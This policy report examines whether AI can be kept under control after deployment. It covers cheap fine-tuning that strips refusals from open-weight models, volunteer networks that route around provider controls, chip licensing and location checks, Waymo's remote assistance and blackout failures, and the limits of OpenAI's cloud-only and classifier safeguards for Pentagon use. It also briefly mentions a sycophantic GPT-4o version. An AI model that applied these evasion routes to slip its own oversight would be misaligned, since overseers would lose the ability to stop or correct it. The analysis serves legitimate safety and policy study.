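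By 2 September people had downloaded the main GLM-5.3 model 94,403 times and a smaller version 441,348 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Few of them could run the main model at home, because its 753 billion parameters take up about 377 GB even at 4 bits each. But anyone can rent a large enough server from a company unconnected to Z.ai, the model's developer. The licence adds a condition for businesses that sell access to the model. If a company ignores it, Z.ai has grounds to complain, but the company's copy still works.

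In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer detect misuse, improve the safeguards, decide who uses the model or withdraw it. The loss is permanent, even if the developer later discovers that the model is more dangerous than expected.

### Removing safeguards by further training

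Further training can cheaply remove a downloaded model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 retraining the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests and kept its general abilities. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for under 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own service for customising models, where OpenAI could inspect the examples or close the account, which a developer can't do when someone retrains a downloaded model on a server the developer doesn't control.

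These results are old, but newer evidence is similar. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. An attacker may not need to spend even that, since Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress this difference, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of recent open-weight models.

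A more promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the data before training. The models withstood further training on 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use dangerous information in their context, so connecting them to a document store that contains it would undo part of the benefit. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because most skills that help someone attack software also help a programmer fix it.

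### Inference shared among volunteers

People who can't afford a large server can share the work. *Petals*, which Alexander Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs open-weight models on volunteers' machines over the internet:

1. Each volunteer downloads a few consecutive layers of the model and announces them in a directory that is itself spread across the participants' machines.
2. The user's computer finds a chain of volunteers who together have all the layers.
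3. It sends intermediate values along the chain, and each volunteer's machine runs its own layers.
4. If a machine disappears, the user's computer sends the values it has saved to a replacement.

In this way a model with 176 billion parameters produced about one token a second on consumer graphics cards. That is slow, but no single operator can end the service. Suppose that a model consists of ten blocks of layers, that five volunteers hold each block, and that half of all volunteers suddenly leave. The chance that a given block loses all five copies is 1/32, so the chance that the whole model survives is:

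(31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 73%

With ten copies of each block, it is 99%. Even if a block did vanish, someone could restore it by downloading its layers again.

A volunteer network has no safety stack unless its members agree to run one, and no company is responsible for what the network does. It is also less private than running the model on one's own machine, because volunteers receive the kind of intermediate values that Fan and Wang turned back into text. For now, renting a server is probably an easier way to avoid a provider's controls. Volunteer networks would matter more if governments made renting difficult.

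### Does serving a model keep it under control?

Many people argue that a company can keep a powerful model under control by never letting the weights leave its servers. Written out, the argument is:

1. The provider has the only usable copies of the weights.
2. Nobody can run the model without a copy or the provider's permission.
3. The provider can tell which users to refuse.
4. Nobody can get the same abilities from another source.
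5. Therefore the provider can withdraw those abilities from anyone it chooses.

Nobody can run a model without its weights, so a provider's control over access depends on having the only copies. That depends on its security, which is harder to guarantee when several cloud companies host the model. Providers often cannot tell which users to refuse, as Anthropic's response to the June order illustrates, but they can still refuse everyone.

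The claim that nobody can get the same abilities elsewhere is the least secure. Rivals can develop a similar model on their own, and they can do it faster through distillation, which means sending a strong model many prompts, collecting its answers and training another model to produce similar ones. The new model isn't an exact copy, but it acquires some of the same abilities, and its developer doesn't need the original's weights. A provider that notices can close the accounts involved, but the developer keeps the answers it has already collected.

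A million answers of 1,000 tokens each make a billion tokens, which is a manageable amount of text. One account limited to 2,000 answers a day would need 500 days to collect that many answers, while a hundred such accounts would need five days.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US models on an industrial scale. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe resellers that hide their customers' identities and premium subscriptions that whole teams share. They call distillation "the core—not merely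 a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

They recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and share what they find with each other and with cloud providers. They also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. This is risky because an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without being told.

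Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers the sharpest part of the advisory to be its challenge to DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million. The agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the data gained through distillation. DeepSeek had written that the figure covered only the final training run. Paying for the answers used in distillation can't have added much either. At $15 per million tokens, the list price for text from Claude Sonnet 4, even ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, or less than 3% of $5.6 million. If the accusation is correct, DeepSeek saved mainly by not having to create equally good training data.

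The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These models include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither could have helped with the original R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but such mistakes make the rest of the account harder to trust when the agencies have published so little of their evidence.

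China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). In July the ministry had claimed that many US companies distil Chinese models. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers had told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that web pages in the training data contained text from such models.

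The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. The agencies put it at the centre of the six companies' work, while Chen and Li credit open-source innovation. Both could be partly right, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Anthropic has separately blamed seven Chinese labs for campaigns against Claude, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measure what distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

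Some evidence suggests that distillation is only one of several factors in how well Chinese models perform. In April 2026 a White House memorandum stated that distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of an earlier GLM model. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model then beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Imitation alone is unlikely to have produced that result, because both rivals are newer than the models that the agencies accuse Z.ai of copying.

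### How much time withheld weights buy

If rivals catch up anyway, withholding the weights gains time, and several groups have tried to measure how much. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. By this measure, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind at the start of December 2026. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). AISI made a similar comparison in July.

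| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 175 days when its weights came out, 177 days on 3 December |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months in October |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months at release |

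The two figures for Kimi differ because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The six to seven months for GLM-5.3 also run up to October, and the gap would be more than a month shorter if it ended on the day the model's weights came out. The shorter figure is the relevant one for a provider deciding whether to publish its own weights, because the provider's advantage ends when the first equivalent model appears.

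The measurements have other weaknesses. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores are based on only a few tests. Developers can also train towards public tests, which makes a model look better than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

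The risk from downloadable models can rise even if the gap between them and closed models holds steady. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the cybersecurity gap has stayed roughly the same, but that anyone can now download a far more capable model than in the spring. On three simulated networks, Kimi matched a closed model released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights.

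By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview was also ahead of GLM-5.3 for about five months. The defenders used that time to find thousands of flaws, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and people install it, which can take months more. Withholding the weights therefore gives defenders a useful head start if they act quickly, but not lasting control over what the model can do.

### The case for open copies

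The June order is one of the best recent arguments for open-weight models. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight through no fault of their own. A company that runs a model on its own machines can't lose access that way, and Vonk adds that nobody can raise the model's price or quietly change it. Nearly 200 US startups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li.

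AISI focuses on security, but it also lists benefits of open-weight models. Organisations can run them without sending any data to the developer, and adapt them to their own tasks. Some safety research requires the weights, including work by one of AISI's teams. Researchers could still study a faulty open model years later, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can now run the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Open-weight models can also cost less. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

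Other users would have no commercial model to rent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phones without a signal.

The argument over access is harder when a model can attack computer networks, because defenders can use it too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous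 models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues for improving everyone's defences instead.

Papadatos has the stronger argument about the most capable new models, because a delay deprives users of only a few months of access, while a release can't be undone. Withholding the weights of a model that diagnoses plant diseases, or of one no stronger than dozens already online, would sacrifice the benefits without protecting anyone.

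### Controls built into chips

Every copy of a model needs a processor to run, whoever has the weights, so some researchers and politicians want to build controls into AI chips. The idea came largely from export policy, as a way to detect chips smuggled to China.

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
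2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and replies.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels at most 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

distance in km ≤ 150 × delay in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away and can't be in China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. A slow reply is ambiguous because the chip may have been smuggled or the network may be congested.

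Offline licences would control use as well as location. James Petrie (2024) proposed a version that needs only new firmware, the basic software that runs a chip. In outline:

1. The chip produces its identity number and a fresh random number.
2. The owner sends both to a licensing body, by memory stick if the chip has no connection.
3. The body signs a message that contains the two numbers and an allowance, such as 720 hours of use.
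4. The chip checks the signature, runs until the allowance is used up and then stops, or slows down drastically, until it gets a new licence.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The licensing body could withdraw permission by not renewing the licence. With 30-day licences, chips in constant use would stop an average of 15 days after the body decided not to renew. Shorter licences would stop them sooner, but a hospital or a bank could then lose the use of its computers because of a few days' delay in the paperwork.

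Compulsory licences for using AI chips appear to remain a proposal, but parts of such a system already exist. AI chips can prove their identity through remote attestation, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that can estimate a chip's location, partly from communication delays. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, called for mandatory location checks on exported AI chips.

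Nvidia opposes built-in off switches, and argued in August 2025 that they would give hackers and hostile governments a way to disable important systems. Buyers also have reason to be nervous. A few days before Nvidia made that argument, China's internet regulator had summoned it over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in one of its chips. The company denied that the chip had them. A country that feared losing its data centres in a dispute with Washington might well buy chips from another supplier, and those would have no such controls.

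The technical objections are also serious. An owner has the chip for years and can attack it physically. Researchers used physical attacks in 2025 to extract signing keys from protected processors. Anyone who stole the licensing body's own key could issue unlimited licences. Millions of chips already in use may not be secure enough for the controls to be added to them.

A chip with these controls can count hours or calculations, but it can't easily distinguish a cyberattack from a weather forecast, so refusing a licence stops both. The controls would also cover only the chips that governments chose to regulate. They might slow down someone who needs thousands of processors to train a model or run many copies, but they would do nothing about a compressed model on a phone, such as the 177-billion-parameter one that Krause ran on an iPhone.

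## What happens when the connection fails

A provider needs a working connection to stop a device from a distance. Many devices need the connection as well, because part of their computing, or a person who helps them, is somewhere else. When the link fails, the result depends on what the device was doing and on what its designers programmed it to do next. They have three main options:

- Stopping safely. The device ends its task in a way that does little harm. For a vehicle this usually means leaving the traffic lane first, and engineers call the result a minimal risk condition.
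- Continuing with reduced ability. The device keeps doing what it can do well alone and drops the rest.
- Continuing unsupervised. The device carries on as before, but nobody at a distance can watch it, correct it or switch it off.

Aurora (2026) told the US senator Edward Markey that if remote staff don't answer a request for help from one of its driverless trucks, the truck manoeuvres to a safe stop, for example by pulling off the freeway.

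### One rule, three machines

Suppose three machines lose their network connections at the same moment. The first is a delivery robot moving along a pavement, which someone in an office normally helps when it gets stuck. The second is a hospital monitor sending a patient's heartbeat to a server, where a model checks it for dangerous rhythms. The third is a car carrying a passenger at 100 km/h.

| | Stop at once | Continue with reduced ability | Continue unsupervised |
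|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Good on a pavement, bad halfway across a road | Good: finish crossing, then wait | Risky, because nobody will notice a mistake |
| Hospital monitor | Dangerous, because no alarm will sound | Good: a simple local alarm for a very fast or slow pulse | Impossible, because the model is on the server |
| Car | Dangerous in a fast lane | Good: drive to a safe place and park | Acceptable only on roads the car can handle alone |

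A law requiring every AI device to shut down when it loses contact would work for the robot on the pavement, but it might kill the patient. Designers have to compare the harm of doing nothing with the harm of a mistake that nobody corrects, and the answer differs between devices. Continuing with reduced ability does best in the table, but it requires preparation, such as building the simple alarm into the monitor before the link fails.

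The number of devices also matters, because people can walk around one stationary robot, but fifty in the same street could block an ambulance.

### What a Waymo car does by itself

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, puts the computers that steer and brake in the car. Communication delays would make it very hard to do this remotely. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and Waymo's remote staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). At 30 metres a second, a car covers 7.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. A full answer takes seconds because a person has to look at the situation, and the car would cover 150 metres in five seconds.

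Waymo's remote staff give its cars advice, which Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares to phoning a friend. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes tasks that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car's software can reject a suggestion, and it resolves most of its requests for help before anyone replies. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They cannot drive the cars remotely, though Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which it has so far used only in training. If a car loses contact with the staff, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

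Outsiders can't check how much the cars depend on this help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The software failed to reject that information, so a working connection can also make a car less safe.

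In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. This is a better test than asking who is driving, and it has to include times when the assistant doesn't answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them, as Fortune (2025) reported.

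Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, however, the software asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator this timeline:

1. The first lights went dark around noon. For several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
2. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power.
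3. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number. Replies slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at intersections.
4. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.
5. It resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the trouble caused by dark traffic lights. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving it. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers had to move. Although the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they still helped to block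 the streets.

The power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. But Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of requests and doesn't mention lost signals. If that is right, the cars could reach the remote centre but had to wait for someone there to be free to answer.

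A small overload is enough to cause long waits. Suppose that 20 people handle these requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour it contains 300 requests, and the next car waits:

300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes

A power cut prompts many cars to send the same request at once, so a team large enough to answer them on normal days will be too small when the city most needs clear roads. The stopped cars can then block each other in. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

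Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests to remote staff. Depending less on staff seems reasonable after 7,000 successful crossings, but a person is less likely to catch the mistake when the software misjudges a dark intersection. The blackout notice presumably also has to reach the cars over a network that the same power cut may have damaged.

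### Off the freeways

In November 2026, Waymo's cars were driving into closed freeway lanes, and the company's quickest way to limit the danger was through its connection to them.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's recall documents list eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), so the last three happened after the attempted repair. The dates are not entirely certain, because a state spokesperson quoted in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dated an entry by three cars to 5 November. Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto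 the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped all its freeway driving, which affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second halt to its freeway rides that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

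On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars:

| Recall | What went wrong | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving in them | No fix by 30 November. Waymo kept the cars off freeways |
| Manual traffic control | A car followed an officer's directions, something then blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed | Software update finished on 6 November, before the recall |

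Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo couldn't yet repair the fault, but it could disable the affected ability in every car and keep the rest of the service running. Phone makers can't do this as quickly because their updates take months to reach everyone. But an update may not work. Federal investigators are examining whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the known violations came after it.

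Waymo, whose service had these failures, has a good crash record. The company calculated that over 271 million driverless miles its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) and Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). That implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. Waymo has an interest in this result, but an independent study covering about 50 million miles also found that its cars crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports.

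Neither comparison captures what happened in the power cut. A car that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes does not add to the crash count. An average over millions of miles is also a poor guide to the risk that hundreds of cars will fail together on one evening.

### When the server fails

A remote service can fail while the network still works. Amazon's incident report traces the AWS outage of October 2025 to two copies of a program that maintained the internet address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. One copy was running late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list during a routine clean-up, which left the database in northern Virginia with no address. Engineers had to restore the address by hand and did so in under three hours, but knock-on failures continued into the next afternoon.

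The AI search service Perplexity went down, as did Amazon's Alexa assistant and Ring doorbells for many users. Some owners of Eight Sleep's heated and cooled mattresses couldn't change the temperature. Adjusting a mattress's temperature doesn't require a remote server, and the company later added Bluetooth control from a phone. This kind of dependence is the easiest to remove because the device already had nearly everything it needed to work without the server.

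A longer outage hit Microsoft from 12 to 14 November 2026. It cut business users off from Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot (Owens, 2026, *Microsoft email, teams goes out globally*). Courts, sheriff's offices and hospitals lost their email (Sellers, 2026, *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage*). Estimates of the insured losses run from $100 million to $700 million (Howard, 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*). Microsoft responded with a "Code Red" programme to improve how it prevents and handles such failures, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026), which puts the length of the outage at 24 hours.

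Sellers suggests that the bigger risk for insurers may be what employees did to keep working during an outage. Someone might paste a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account without supervision, and the hospital may never learn of it.

Each remote service that a device requires adds to the time it is out of action. Suppose that a device needs a mobile network, a cloud service and a model provider, and that each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three work together for:

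0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time

The device is then unusable for about 26 hours a year instead of 9. The failures may also coincide with an emergency, as they did in San Francisco.

### Robots that carry their own model

A robot that handles objects can't wait long for a server, because a cup may slip before the answer arrives. In Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, introduced in March 2025, a large part runs in the cloud and interprets the camera images and the instruction, while a small part on the robot turns the result into movements. The cloud part responds in under 160 milliseconds, and the whole loop takes about 250. Each result covers several movements, so the robot can still adjust its motion 50 times a second. It can keep moving through a normal network delay, but if the link fails, it soon runs out of movements to make.

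In June 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs entirely on the robot, so it can fold clothes or unzip a bag without a network connection. Developers can teach it a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations. Carolina Parada, who leads the robotics team, described it as suitable for places with poor connections. She said at the time that the version that also uses the cloud was still more powerful, though the local model's strength had surprised her colleagues.

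The local model also lacks a safeguard found in the full system, where a separate reasoning model checks whether an instruction is safe before the robot acts on it. The on-device release contains only the model that produces movements, so developers have to add such a check themselves, along with ordinary limits on force and speed. Google DeepMind suggested using a cloud model for the check. With that setup, the robot would either stop when the link failed or continue without the check, so a lost connection would still affect it even though its main model runs locally. The limits on force and speed are easier to keep on the robot because they don't require a large model.

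### The check-in conflict

A provider could require a device to get permission from a server before acting. The provider could then stop the device by refusing permission, but a network failure would stop it too. A device that needs no permission keeps working through an outage, but the provider can't stop it by refusing permission.

A compromise is to let each permission last for a fixed time. Suppose that a device renews its permission constantly while it is online, and that each permission lasts T hours. If the network then fails for L hours, the device is out of action for:

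L − T hours, or not at all if T is longer than L

If a device needs the provider's permission to run and each permission lasts T hours, a 24-hour outage stops the device for 23 hours when T is 1 and doesn't stop it at all when T is 24. But the device also keeps running for T hours if someone deliberately cuts the connection to prevent the provider from stopping it. The hours of service lost in an outage of L hours and the hours without control after a deliberate cut always add up to at least L, so if L is long, no choice of T makes both short.

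The device can't easily avoid this by working out why the link failed, because a broken cable, a jammed signal and a router unplugged by the owner can all look the same from inside the device. An owner who controls the software may be able to remove the permission check, as they can with a licence check on a downloaded model.

Designers can reduce the conflict by requiring permission for some actions and not others. A car should never need permission to brake or pull over, but it could need recent permission to enter a freeway. If the link failed during a freeway trip, the car could still finish the trip or leave at the next exit. A factory robot could need permission to begin a new job but not to put down what it is holding. The hospital monitor should sound its alarm without needing permission, because a patient may die if the alarm doesn't sound, while a false alarm only takes up a few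 minutes of a nurse's time.

A stop button on the device works without a network, but someone has to be near enough to press it, so it cannot be used on a drone in flight. In San Francisco, emergency workers moved two Waymo cars by hand, but they could not have done that quickly for hundreds.

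## Keeping a military model in the cloud as a safeguard

Nobody can shut off a model running on a drone in flight, so a company that wants to keep its model out of autonomous weapons has good reason to keep the weights off the drone. OpenAI offered keeping its models in the cloud as a safeguard in February 2026, when it agreed to supply them for the Pentagon's classified work. The Pentagon is a hard test of this safeguard because it works in secret and writes many of its own rules. Anthropic had already supplied it with Claude on different terms, and two courts have since considered how much control Anthropic kept over its models after delivering them.

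### Two restrictions and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of the model. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI can do.

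On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, a label that can bar a company from military contracts. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

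### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, sets three limits on the Pentagon's use of its models: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Its argument about weapons can be written like this:

1. A fully autonomous weapon needs a model that runs on the weapon itself.
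2. OpenAI's models stay in the cloud, and none of them run on edge devices.
3. OpenAI runs the classifiers around its models and can update them.
4. Therefore the Pentagon can't power fully autonomous weapons with these models, and OpenAI can verify that it doesn't.

If such weapons really need a model on board and OpenAI's models stay in the cloud, the Pentagon can't use those models to run the weapons, even if nobody monitors it. The classifiers are then an extra check.

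Surveillance is different because it doesn't need a model on a device. Someone searching millions of Americans' records would do it in a data centre anyway. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it lists cloud-only deployment among its reasons for confidence about weapons but not about surveillance.

### Weapons that use a distant model

According to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), autonomous warfare with Claude could involve the model identifying an object as a military target, determining that the criteria for an attack are met, and launching a strike. The model could do all three while running in a data centre.

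A large model kept in the cloud can still choose a target without anyone's approval. Suppose a drone circles over a road and sends pictures to a server, where the model picks out a truck, checks it against the rules it was given and sends back the truck's position. A simple autopilot then flies the drone to the truck. If the answer takes three seconds and the truck is parked, the delay makes no difference. If the truck is moving at 15 metres a second, it will have travelled 45 metres by the time the answer arrives, so the drone also needs a small tracking program to follow it.

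According to The Atlantic in March 2026, Anthropic rejected an offer similar to OpenAI's for this reason. Because networked drones can draw on models in the cloud, the boundary between cloud and edge is a gradient. Some rough steps along it would be:

| What the cloud model does | What the drone does by itself | How soon it needs an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises intelligence before the flight | Flies a planned route | Hours |
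| Proposes targets for an officer to approve | Flies to an approved target | Minutes |
| Chooses a target from live video, with no approval | Flies to the position it receives | Seconds |
| Steers the drone onto a moving target | Runs the motors | A fraction of a second |

Only steering needs faster responses than a distant data centre can give. Keeping the model in the cloud doesn't prevent it from choosing targets from live video, which would count as autonomous warfare under the court's description.

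OpenAI could reply that a weapon that depends on a server is not *fully* autonomous. An enemy can jam the link, and a weapon that has to keep working after losing its connection needs its own model. On that definition, OpenAI's claim about weapons is true, but its promise covers fewer weapons than most readers would assume. The restriction is still worth having because it excludes the weapons that would be hardest to call back, and a weapon that relies on a server stops choosing targets when somebody shuts the server off.

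### What the contract covers

How much the safeguard achieves also depends on what counts as the cloud. A private cloud can be on its user's own premises, so a rack of servers on a warship might qualify, even though it could be a few kilometres from the drones it serves and respond to them quickly over the ship's own radio. OpenAI rules out "edge devices" but does not say whether they include such servers.

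Critics have pointed out that the full contract is unpublished. The passages OpenAI has released cover what the Pentagon may use the system for and which laws it must follow. The cloud-only rule appears in OpenAI's description of the deal but not in those passages, so outsiders can't check how the rule is worded in the contract or whether the Pentagon could ask to change it.

The published clause on weapons is narrower than the limit OpenAI announced, which was that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract forbids this only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cites the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which doesn't ban autonomous weapons but calls for thorough testing and appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

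OpenAI argues that a later change in law or policy wouldn't loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. This is only partly clear from the text. The contract gives the directive's date, January 2023, in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

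### What OpenAI's classifiers can verify

OpenAI's control of the classifiers is an advantage because the company can add a new check immediately, as it can for its commercial users. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack and won't supply models without safeguards.

A classifier on the server can check requests and answers, so it could catch someone who openly asked the model to guide a weapon. But the limit on weapons is about human control, and any review by an officer before firing would happen after the answer has left the server. A request to find every truck in a set of photographs looks the same whether a planner wants to count the trucks or a program is about to attack them. The Pentagon could also have OpenAI's model label the objects while other software decides what to attack, which would leave the classifier with no decision to check.

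The surveillance limit has a similar weakness. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a promise that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through data bought from companies. A classifier can flag a request that involves thousands of Americans' records, but it can't easily determine what the user intended. The same update excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, unless they sign a new agreement. That exclusion should be easier to verify, provided OpenAI can check who holds the accounts.

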